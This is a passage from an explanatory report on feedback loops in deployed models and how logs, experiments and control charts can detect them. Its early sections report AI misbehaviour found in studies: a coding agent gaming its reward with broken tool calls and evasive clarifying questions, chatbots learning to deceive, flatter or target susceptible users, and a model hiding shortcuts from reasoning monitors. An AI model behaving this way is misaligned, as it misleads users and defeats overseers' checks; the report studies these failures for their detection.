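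Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's interactions with the current version. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and runs tests to check that it has not become worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. Because the cycle is so short, the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour rather than from that of an older version, which might have made different mistakes.

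Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a trial with users. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures reflect benefit more closely than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually had some chance to see whether it works. But most of this feedback arrives within an hour, so a bug that appears the following week would not affect it.

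### Two ways round the penalty

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. It sometimes wrote calls that the tools could not accept, and Cursor at first dropped these cases from the training data. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success receives a reward of 1 and failure receives −1. On a hard task with a 20 per cent chance of success, a genuine attempt receives −0.6 on average. A broken call received no reward or penalty, because the case never reached the training data. Training therefore made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely but not broken calls, so broken calls became more common. When Cursor put them back in the data as failures, each one received −1, which made a genuine attempt the better choice.

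This is an unusual selective-labels problem because the model's own output determined which of its failures were recorded. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

In the other failure, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, so the company did not want to eliminate them, but the reward never made asking a question worse than making a risky edit, however many Composer had already asked. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised.

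Checking the quality of the remaining edits might not have revealed this problem. Suppose programmers make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and half of the risky ones. If the agent attempts every request, they keep 82 of 100 edits. If it responds to every risky request with a question, they keep 72 of 80, so the share of edits they keep rises from 82 to 90 per cent while the agent gets less done. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this explains its reported gain, but ruling it out would require the editing rate from the same trial.

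Frequent retraining can both spread and repair such errors. In the watch-time example, a temporary mistake took about seven retrainings to halve when feedback was strong, which is seven months for a firm that retrains monthly and a day and a half for one that retrains every five hours. The comparison is loose, because Cursor adjusts its existing model a little each time instead of fitting a new one. A steady fault in the reward would also affect the model sooner, so the company has less time to notice it.

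Cursor has since added a way to correct individual mistakes. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, one faulty tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for a whole task. The newer method inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of available tools, and uses the model's improved response to adjust its behaviour at that step only. Learning therefore depends less on users noticing each error.

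### An early experiment on susceptible users

Neither company reported that its model treated some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings could have that effect. They used small models now well behind the state of the art, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Other language models simulated the users.

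The simulated users talked about personal problems, tried to book travel, asked whether to do something harmful or discussed politics. They then gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, let the new version talk to more users and repeated the process. This is one of the few experiments to run the loop over several versions of a model.

The original model had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Within a few rounds of retraining, it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if that was what they wanted to hear. In the travel task, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it began to claim that the booking had succeeded.

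In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that task with a mixture in which as few as 2 per cent of users did so. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The other users' feedback did not prevent this, because the model could please both groups by treating them differently. If it had to treat everyone alike, it would lose far more approval from the majority than it gained from the few.

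Ordinary tests missed the problem. Standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Two attempted remedies had mixed results:

- Adding examples from safety data sets did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.
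- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the travel task, the model stopped lying about bookings and started to talk people out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

One objection is that the model was bound to give harmful answers because the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward them. Williams and colleagues reply that the result needs only a small minority of real people to rate answers this way. That is plausible, given what Sharma and colleagues later found in users' ratings of Claude. It is uncertain whether such people leave enough ratings to matter, and whether the same thing would happen in a large commercial model that has many other rewards.

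### Hearts as a reward in a live chatbot

Han and colleagues ran a closer test of commercial practice on users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a user would give an answer a heart. They used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot based on Llama 3. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but different weights for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

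| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7 per cent increase in the middle row is less certain, as its margin of error runs from less than 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

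In the training data, answers containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one when they finish a pleasant chat. The models trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that gave hearts the most weight had learned to produce this sign of a satisfying conversation even when the conversation wasn't satisfying. It sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who had typed something unclear.

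Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the answers became more cheerful. Han and colleagues reported no targeted manipulation, but they examined the models by reading examples and measuring average sentiment, and Williams and colleagues had shown that averages can hide harm to a small group.

The trial covers only one turn of the loop. If Meta trained its next reward model on these conversations, the link between "bye" and hearts might weaken, since few people would give a heart to a chatbot that cut them off, which would correct the error. People did seem to like the cheerfulness, though, so later versions could become even more cheerful.

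Sharma and colleagues tested a newer system, though not in live use. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that foster false beliefs or take over people's decisions, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best answer to each prompt. Its picks were about as likely to be harmful in this way as answers picked without it, so it neither reproduced the full bias in users' raw ratings nor corrected the problem. The result is approximate because the prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy.

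### A habit that outlived its reward

Removing a faulty reward may not be enough if other versions of a model have already learned from it. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in unrelated answers with GPT-5.1. Mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training included a reward that happened to favour metaphors about creatures.

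The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The other third came from answers in which nobody had asked for that personality, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit of mentioning goblins. This can happen when developers reuse a model's answers as later training examples, since a rewarded phrase then appears in those examples as normal good writing.

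This case shows how long a mistake can last, although the reward did not come from users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5, whose training had started before staff found the cause. A slight increase in flattery that spread the same way would be much harder to find than goblins, which are easy to spot and search for.

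### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to find out whether a model is gaming its reward. Training can spoil this evidence, as Google discovered by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The penalty was meant to discourage the shortcuts themselves, but by mistake it also applied to the written reasoning.

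The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during training, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

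If those features track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and those with some mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop in how often words about shortcuts appeared would then mostly reflect briefer or vaguer mentions. A developer who counted those words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

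This small run did not produce a released model, and the reward did not come from users. But a company that found plans to flatter people in its model's reasoning might be tempted to penalise them, and Google's result suggests that the plans could then disappear from the reasoning while the flattery continued. Reading the reasoning is an imperfect check even without such a penalty. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model's private reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

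### The case for learning from users

Despite these failures, companies have reasons not to rely only on paid annotators, who rate answers according to written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not match what ordinary users want. Users know what they were trying to do and whether an answer helped, and they far outnumber annotators. OpenAI also still considers its users' ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

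Reactions can also predict other reactions well. Across ten earlier updates to Meta's chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live trials. The scores are therefore an easy way to predict whether people will like a new version, but they do not show whether it is better for them.

Jackson and colleagues argue, by contrast, that users' reactions can expose cheating. Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments, and it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real programmers want working code, so they react badly to cheating, and each attempt to cheat draws attention to a flaw in the reward.

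The argument is convincing when a programmer runs the code and sees it fail. It is weaker when a person asks a chatbot whether their family is plotting against them, because agreement may feel helpful and nothing in the conversation will reveal the mistake. In the GPT-4o trial, for example, users were free to object to the flattery, but on average they responded well to it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

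The best-tested precaution is to give users' reactions a small weight. In Meta's randomised trial, the version with a weight of 0.1 had no obvious cases of repeated goodbyes and lost much less helpfulness than the version with 0.3, but it still produced "bye" nearly three times as often as the version that gave hearts no weight. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for answers that also score well on helpfulness, but they left this for later work.

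Cursor's experience supports tracking a model's behavior as well as its reward. A falling editing rate revealed a fault that an average score could have hidden, and changing the reward stopped the decline. Including failed calls in the data fixed the other fault. The evidence is the company's own before-and-after account, not a controlled test, but the mechanism in both cases is clear enough to make the account credible.

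Filtering has a weaker record. Its results in simulations were mixed. Meta also tried to filter unsafe examples out of its heart data, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request, even when it should refuse. The filter made only a marginal difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

The hands-on testers of GPT-4o noticed something that did not show up in the numbers. One incident can't show how often such testers are right, or how many good updates they would have blocked. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour stop a release even when user trials look good, to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some versions early. Because the company had kept the previous version ready, it could undo the update within days.

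OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible if the company can measure it, but the most convenient measure is whether people come back. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. According to the Times's reporting, frequent return visits also made the sycophantic version of GPT-4o look like a success. In the experiment on personal conflicts, people wanted to return to the model that made them less willing to make peace.

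A company could instead ask users some weeks later whether the advice had worked out. That would catch the failed business plan and the message someone regretted sending. It would be less likely to catch a false belief that the user still held, so someone else would have to judge the model's answers in those conversations.

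## Logs and tests that can reveal a feedback loop

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o looked good while the model was learning to flatter people. Accuracy charts can be similarly misleading, because retraining usually adds data, and more data can raise a model's overall accuracy while a particular error grows.

### Better accuracy, worse labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Data Feedback Loops*. They imagined a website where some people tag their photos by hand, others accept a model's tags, and the model's owner later collects both kinds as training data. For the experiment, they selected pictures from a collection of 5 million synthetic images in ten classes so that half showed dogs, nine times as many as any other class.

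The researchers trained the first model on 50,000 correctly labelled pictures. In each round, they added 5,000 more, some with correct labels and some labelled by the latest model, and trained a new model from scratch on the whole collection. After 90 rounds, the collection held 500,000 pictures.

| Share of new labels that came from the model | Rise in accuracy | Rise in share of pictures labelled "dog" |
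|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The true share of dogs stayed at 50 per cent throughout, so the rise in the last column is entirely error. The rise is small, but an accuracy chart would have shown only improvement.

The error was much larger in a second experiment, which used photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In activities where about 70 per cent of the people were women, the first model labelled 90 per cent as female. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female reached 95 per cent when the model supplied half of the new labels, and 97 per cent when it supplied four-fifths. In activities with mostly men, the labels shifted towards men, so a count across all the photographs could have hidden both errors.

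Taori and Hashimoto explain the cause with pictures of health workers in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing visible distinguishes them. A model that labels everyone a nurse is right two-thirds of the time, while one that assigns labels at random in the correct proportions is right only five times in nine. Only the second model keeps doctors in the data, so choosing the more accurate one removes them.

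The researchers also prove that if each model adds at most δ to the bias already in its training data, and extra data does not increase δ, the total added bias can never exceed δ divided by the share of new labels that come from people. With δ at one percentage point, the limit is two points when people supply half the new labels and five when they supply a fifth. The formula is the same as the faulty clock's limit, e / (1 − φ), with δ in place of e and the model's share of new labels in place of φ. The limit is useful only when δ is small. In the photographs of activities, the first model was already off by 20 points, so the limit allowed a female share above 100 per cent.

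Taori and Hashimoto could see the bias because they knew the true label of every picture. A company that tested its model on pictures from the same website would be checking some of the model's answers against labels the model itself had supplied earlier. To avoid that, the company would need a record of who or what supplied each label.

### What a log needs to hold

An audit log has to cover each case separately, because nobody can break an average down again later.

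| What the log holds | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Did outcomes change when the model changed? |
| Inputs, as the model received them | Did the model start to score different kinds of people? |
| Prediction | How strongly do outcomes respond to predictions? |
| Chance of each possible action | How much should each case count, if some kinds rarely led to action? |
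| Action taken | Was the forecast wrong, or did somebody prevent the outcome? |
| Outcome | Was the prediction right, even by the organisation's own measure? |
| Who recorded the outcome, how and when | Had that person seen the prediction, or gone looking because of it? |
| Later corrections, with the original entry | Did an earlier version learn from an entry that turned out to be false? |

A log of a model's inputs can help distinguish a failing model from a change in the patients it scores. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) used stored predictions to check a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that warns of suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In the model's first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136, after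 the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original kind of patient, the number was 22. Without a record of whom the model was scoring, the hospital might have retrained a model that still worked.

When software chooses an action, it can log the probability of choosing that action. When a doctor chooses, analysts have to estimate the probability from similar cases, and they can do that well only if the log includes whatever influenced the doctor.

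An outcome can also depend on whether the person who records it has seen the model's score. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways a score for hospital readmission can distort its own evaluation. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because an earlier score put that person at high risk, and the readmission then counts as a correct prediction. A reviewer could look for this by comparing the decisions of doctors who had seen the score with those of doctors who had not, but only if the log records who had seen it.

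Developers also need to keep each model version's logs after replacing that version. Fybish and Susnjak cite work by Khritankov which found that a loop's effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### Making a log hard to alter

An organisation that expects criticism has a motive to alter its records. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. For each new entry, the software computes a code from the entry and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes entry 500, recomputing the chain gives codes that don't match the recorded ones for that entry and every entry after it.

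Someone with full control of the system could recompute the whole chain. The organisation can guard against this by regularly sending the latest code in the chain to an outsider, such as an auditor, who can check it against the log years later. Staff can still correct mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one.

Numbering every case when it arrives, before the model processes it, at least makes gaps visible when staff leave cases out, as Cursor did with broken tool calls in its training data. A hash chain cannot reveal these omissions.

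The chain also does not make an entry true. It would preserve the extra minute from the faulty video clock. Davis and colleagues encountered a real example of misleading records with Vanderbilt's other model, which predicts readmission. If a patient went back to a different hospital, Vanderbilt's records showed no readmission. Towards the end of the study, readmissions may have been falling relative to the model's forecasts. That could mean better care, an out-of-date model, or more patients going to other hospitals. Those hospitals' records might settle the question, but a more secure copy of Vanderbilt's log would not.

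### When a log reveals the effect of predictions

Even a complete and accurate log may not show how far predictions changed the outcomes. A model normally gives the same prediction whenever it gets the same inputs, so the log doesn't show how the same kind of case would have turned out under a different prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when a log is enough to determine the effect of predictions on outcomes.

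Suppose a platform's model predicts that people will watch half of any video. It predicts 10 minutes for a 20-minute video, and the log shows that people watch 12. Several combinations of stable signal and feedback strength fit this result equally well.

| Stable signal s | Feedback strength φ | Watch time if the next model predicts 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

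Videos of other lengths don't help if the stable signal is also proportional to length. The platform can find out which row is right by deploying the next model, as long as nothing else changes, but it may want to know beforehand.

Fitting a model to inputs and outcomes alone ignores the effect of predictions on outcomes. If that effect is linear with slope φ, the average squared error rises by φ² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. With φ = 0.5 and predictions that differ by four minutes, the increase is 0.25 × 16 = 4 squared minutes, equivalent to being wrong by two minutes.

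Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest training an extra model to estimate the outcome from both the inputs and the recorded prediction. They prove that this can isolate the effect of predictions in three situations.

- **The predictions include some randomness.** If chance alone gave one 20-minute video a prediction of 9 minutes and another 11, and people watched for 11.5 and 12.5 on average, then φ is 0.5. The log supports conclusions only about predictions that the old model could have given to that kind of case.
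- **The prediction follows a more complicated pattern than the stable signal.** If the stable signal rises with length in a straight line but the prediction curves upwards, any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. This requires knowing that the stable signal really is a straight line.
- **The model sorts cases into categories.** People just above and just below the cut-off for "high risk" are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is due to the label. For people far from it, the estimate depends on the label having the same effect on everyone.

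A test of the approach added simulated effects to 200,000 census records. In each of these situations, including the recorded prediction removed the extra error, and a small amount of randomness was enough. But when the prediction was an exact linear function of the inputs, including it made forecasts worse than leaving it out. An analyst therefore has to check which situation applies before trusting the result.

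The proofs assume that predictions change only the outcome, and only for the person concerned. They don't cover borrowers who alter their own features, or drivers who affect one another's journeys. Randomness may also be unacceptable. A lender would have to set some interest rates by chance, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out.

### A checkerboard of predictions

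Some tests temporarily replace the model's predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces one for streaming data. It is meant to detect drift that the model causes and ignore drift that comes from outside.

One method divides cases into two groups by the value of one feature, such as applicants with low and high incomes. It predicts "yes" for every case in one group and "no" for every case in the other, regardless of the correct answer. The groups swap predictions after a fixed number of cases, usually 1,000 in tests of the method. A plot of the predictions over time looks like a checkerboard.

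Within each period, the method compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. If correct predictions attract more cases of the same kind, the cases that the pattern happened to label correctly should be more common in the last 100. A statistical test checks whether their share changed differently from the share of wrongly labelled cases. Over many periods, an outside trend is unlikely to look like feedback, because it should not keep reversing direction each time the two groups swap.

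The researchers generated their own data because they knew of no real data set with confirmed drift of this kind. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run. Longer periods made detection easier, since the loop had more time to build up. In one set of runs, correct predictions made similar cases rarer, as when fraudsters abandon a tactic that the bank has learned to spot. The detection method found the loop in every run at a moderate strength, in half of them at a tenth of that strength and in 4 per cent at a hundredth. With no loop, it gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of runs, so it could not distinguish the faintest loops from no loop.

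Across all the experiments, false alarms occurred in 0 to 20 per cent of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this low, but the upper end is well above the 1 per cent expected from their statistical threshold. A reviewer who relied on a single alarm could easily blame the wrong model.

Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the groups swapped. Gradual change can still make the method give a wrong result if a cluster of cases happens to move from one group to the other during a period.

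The researchers also tried two standard drift detectors. One checks for rising errors, and it never detected the loop because the loop was self-fulfilling and did not increase errors. The other monitors the mix of incoming cases. It detected all but the weakest loops when it ran alongside a model that caused them, but a change in the outside world would have triggered the same alarm.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also added artificial feedback loops to three real data sets. Their method detected the loops almost perfectly in 4,269 loan applications and 3,276 water samples, except at the lowest loop strength. It failed completely on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which only 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. At that rate, only about one in six windows of 100 transactions contains a fraud, so there is almost nothing to compare.

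Detection also depends on timing. It became less reliable when an ordinary model handled a quarter of the cases during the test, because that model soon brought the data to a stable point. Once the data stop changing, no drift detector can find the loop, however strongly the model still influences people.

The method also requires the organisation to make wrong predictions on purpose. A video platform might tolerate that for an hour, but a bank would have to approve or reject a thousand people according to which side of a line they fell on, and the researchers accept that this may be unethical. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions at random while the organisation is still collecting training data and has no model, then comparing the outcomes. That would reveal an effect before deployment, although people would still be subject to arbitrary predictions. The number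 of cases required can also be impractical. By a standard calculation, an organisation needs about 15,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a prediction raises the rate of an outcome from 10 to 11 per cent.

### When the model and the world both move

Barboza (2026) points out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of drift describe a change in the data without identifying which part of the process that produced the data changed. Barboza's simulations suggest that different causes leave different patterns in the data, which might make it possible to tell the causes apart.

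In practice several causes usually act together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat each new batch of data as a mixture. A share α comes from a source that the model cannot affect, and the rest responds to the model. They extend the earlier theorem about when retraining settles. At each moment there is a model that would be stable under current conditions, and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most

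(1 − α) × εβ / γ

Suppose applicants react so strongly that εβ / γ is 1.5. If all the data respond to the model, the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge. If half the data are unaffected by the model, the factor falls to 0.75 and each retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. But outside changes may also move that point, in which case a model retrained on last month's data will always lag behind it.

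Lee and Zrnic tested how outside data affect a retrained model in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people. When the outside data stayed the same between rounds, a larger share of them helped the model stay close to the stable point. When the outside data varied randomly, a larger share kept the model further from that point. A lender therefore cannot assume that outside influences will weaken a feedback loop and make retraining safer.

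Their theory takes α as given and does not explain how to estimate it from data. A random hold-out set would help estimate it. In the watch-time example with φ = 0.5, suppose average viewing rises from 15 to 19.5 minutes after a retraining, while viewing of a random set of videos that the platform never promotes rises from 10 to 12. The main log alone shows only the total increase of 4.5 minutes. With the hold-out set, we can attribute 2 minutes of that increase to outside changes and the other 2.5 to the model.

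### Correcting for outcomes that an alert prevented

When doctors act on an alert and prevent the predicted event, the log records the alert as a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) offers a way to estimate how accurate the alerts would have looked if nobody had acted on them.

One measure they correct is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts followed by the predicted event. Let A mean that a patient has an alert, D that the event happens, and D₀ that it would have happened without the model. The true PPV is P(D₀ | A), the chance of D₀ among patients with alerts, whereas the PPV calculated from the log is P(D | A).

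Ansari and colleagues assume that the model affects care only through its alerts. Patients without an alert then have the same outcomes either way, so any difference that the model makes to the total comes from patients with one:

P(D) − P(D₀) = P(A) × [P(D | A) − P(D₀ | A)]

They call the left-hand side the causal effect of the model, CE. It is negative if the alerts prevent events. Dividing by P(A) and rearranging gives the corrected value:

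true PPV = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

Suppose a hospital's model issues alerts for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of those 200 would deteriorate without the model. Treatment after the alerts prevents deterioration in 60 of those 100. Another 50 patients deteriorate without an alert.

| | In the log | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with alerts who deteriorate | 40 | 100 |
| Patients without alerts who deteriorate | 50 | 50 |
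| Positive predictive value | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients who had an alert) | 44% | 67% |

Here CE is −60 / 1,000, or −0.06, and P(A) is 0.2. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct.

The hospital can't observe CE because it doesn't know which patients the alerts saved. To estimate it, the hospital multiplies the share of patients treated by the average effect of treatment on them, once for the period before deployment and once for the period after, then subtracts the first result from the second. If treatment lowers risk by 40 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 10 to 25 per cent, CE is (−0.4 × 0.25) − (−0.4 × 0.10) = −0.06.

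Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40 per cent below its true value and the uncorrected PPV about 65 per cent below. The corrected figures were close to the true ones. In a separate simulation based on a published hospital model, treatment became more frequent and effective while the model's real ability to identify patients at risk stayed the same. The measured AUC still fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing.

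The weak point is the estimate of the treatment's effect, which is right only if the hospital has recorded everything that influenced both whom doctors treated and how patients fared. No log can confirm this, because a log doesn't show what was left out of it. If doctors tend to treat patients who look frail and nobody records the frailty, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. In the example, an error of 10 percentage points in the treatment's effect would shift the corrected PPV by 7.5 points. The error is smaller when the model changes who gets a treatment but not how many do, as in an intensive care unit that is always full.

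The simulations could not test this weakness. In all four scenarios, the simulated clinicians ignored information that only they had, so the assumption held automatically. The good results are therefore stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that the method would perform well in a real hospital. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and to one prediction per patient, whereas many hospital alarms update their scores continually.

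### Charts that sound an alarm

Control charts, which came from factory inspection, have the simpler purpose of detecting whether a model has become worse. The kind that Feng and colleagues adapted for medicine keeps a running total of the gaps between predictions and outcomes. One patient with an unexpected outcome hardly changes the total, but a small persistent gap adds up until the total crosses a limit and triggers an alarm.

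Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, applied such a chart only to patients who had not received the extra treatment, because an alert could not have prevented their outcomes. These patients are mostly low-risk, so they do not represent all patients. The researchers prove that the chart still works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded details, doctors' treatment decisions are unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The second allows doctors to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting distortion stays constant over time. Under the second assumption, the chart may start from the wrong level but will still detect a change correctly.

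A test of the chart used records of 2,434 surgical patients and a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May, when the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The test replayed old records, and doctors had not been using the model.

In simulations, the chart was slow to detect a problem that mainly affected high-risk patients if doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50 per cent, because few high-risk patients were left to monitor. When the problem affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, how much doctors trusted the model made little difference. Retraining delayed alarms by about 80 patients on average after a large change. After a smaller change, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because the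 updates often fixed the model first. Such updates are welcome if the outside world has changed, but in a case like the radiotherapy example, retraining would hide the harm.

The 2023 paper compares six procedures for monitoring a risk score that prompts follow-up appointments after patients leave hospital. Simply charting the recorded accuracy gave erratic results, because follow-up changed patients' outcomes as soon as the model came into use. The procedure that most reliably detected a decline checked for any group of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. Assigning follow-up at random sped up detection of problems among patients who got an appointment, but slowed it among those who did not, because it left fewer of them to observe.

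A chart can alert a hospital to a change but doesn't estimate how accurate the model now is, and Ansari and colleagues present their correction partly as a remedy for this. They also argue that the 2023 procedures suit only treatments introduced together with the model. But the chart of untreated patients doesn't require an estimate of the treatment's effect, which is the least certain part of the correction. A hospital could reasonably use the chart to detect a change and the correction to roughly estimate its size, as long as it remembers that unrecorded reasons for treatment can distort both.

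### What an outside reviewer can test

A reviewer with the log and the saved model versions can first rerun old inputs through the version that the log says scored them. If the predictions do not match the logged ones, something in the log is wrong. What else the reviewer can learn depends largely on whether the organisation made any of its decisions at least partly at random.

| Question | When the log is enough | When it is not |
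|---|---|---|
| Did accuracy change because the model now scores different people? | It holds the inputs for every case | Staff left some cases out |
| Do predictions change outcomes? | Some predictions were random, or actions changed at a clear cut-off | The same inputs always led to the same prediction, so the reviewer needs an experiment |
| How would rarely chosen cases have turned out? | Every case had a known chance of selection above zero | Some had no chance, so an experiment must give them one |
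| Did the drift come from the model or the world? | It includes a random hold-out set | There is no such set, so the organisation must create one |
| Is the recorded outcome true? | Never | The reviewer needs an independent measurement, such as a random audit |

Outsiders can sometimes run the experiment themselves. Researchers used a browser extension to rearrange Google's search results, which was possible because the results appeared on users' own screens. Outsiders can't vary a bank's or hospital's decisions this way, so a reviewer needs the organisation's cooperation.

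An organisation can make a feedback loop easier to detect by randomising a small share of its decisions from the start, where that is safe and lawful, and logging the probability of each decision. A reviewer can then treat the log as the record of an experiment three years later. If every decision followed a fixed rule, the reviewer can still compare cases near a cut-off, but would have to start an experiment and wait for new outcomes to learn about the other cases.

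## Rules that require logs, monitoring and review

An organisation may avoid logging every decision and randomising a few of them because doing so makes its own mistakes easier to find. Regulators can require logs and checks. The European Union's AI Act, the US rules for medical devices and the US guidance on banks' models each do this differently, and using an invented score as an example makes them easier to compare.

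### A score whose records slowly get worse

Suppose a company sells a hospital a score that estimates each discharged patient's chance of an emergency readmission, and retrains it every quarter on the hospital's records. For one kind of patient, the risk without extra care is 30 per cent. Each percentage point of the score leads to enough extra care to lower the risk by half a point, so φ is −0.5. The score has settled at 20 per cent, which is also the true rate.

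Then another hospital opens nearby. Some patients go there when they fall ill, and the first hospital records them as not readmitted. Its records miss 0.6 per cent of patients in the first quarter, 1.2 per cent in the second, and so on.

| Quarter | Score | True readmission rate | Recorded rate | Gap between score and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.4% | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 18.7% | 20.7% | 18.3% | 0.4 points |
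| 8 | 17.1% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 0.4 points |

If the company investigates only when the gap in a single quarter exceeds two points, it will never investigate. Each retraining fits the score to the latest faulty records, so the visible gap stays small while the error grows. By the eighth quarter the score is 4.4 points too low, and the true rate has risen because patients with lower scores get less care.

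Adding up the quarterly gaps would reveal a problem sooner, since the total passes two points in the fifth quarter. But improving care could produce the same total, so someone has to trace patients to other hospitals to find out whether readmissions are missing. In a random sample of 1,000 patients from the eighth quarter, they would expect to find about 48 missing readmissions.

A bank could have a similar problem with a score for missed payments if its staff recorded more and more missed payments as agreed payment holidays. Suppose a higher score led to a higher interest rate, with φ at 0.5, and the records got worse at the same pace. The quarterly gap would then approach 1.2 points, still too small to prompt an investigation.

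### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

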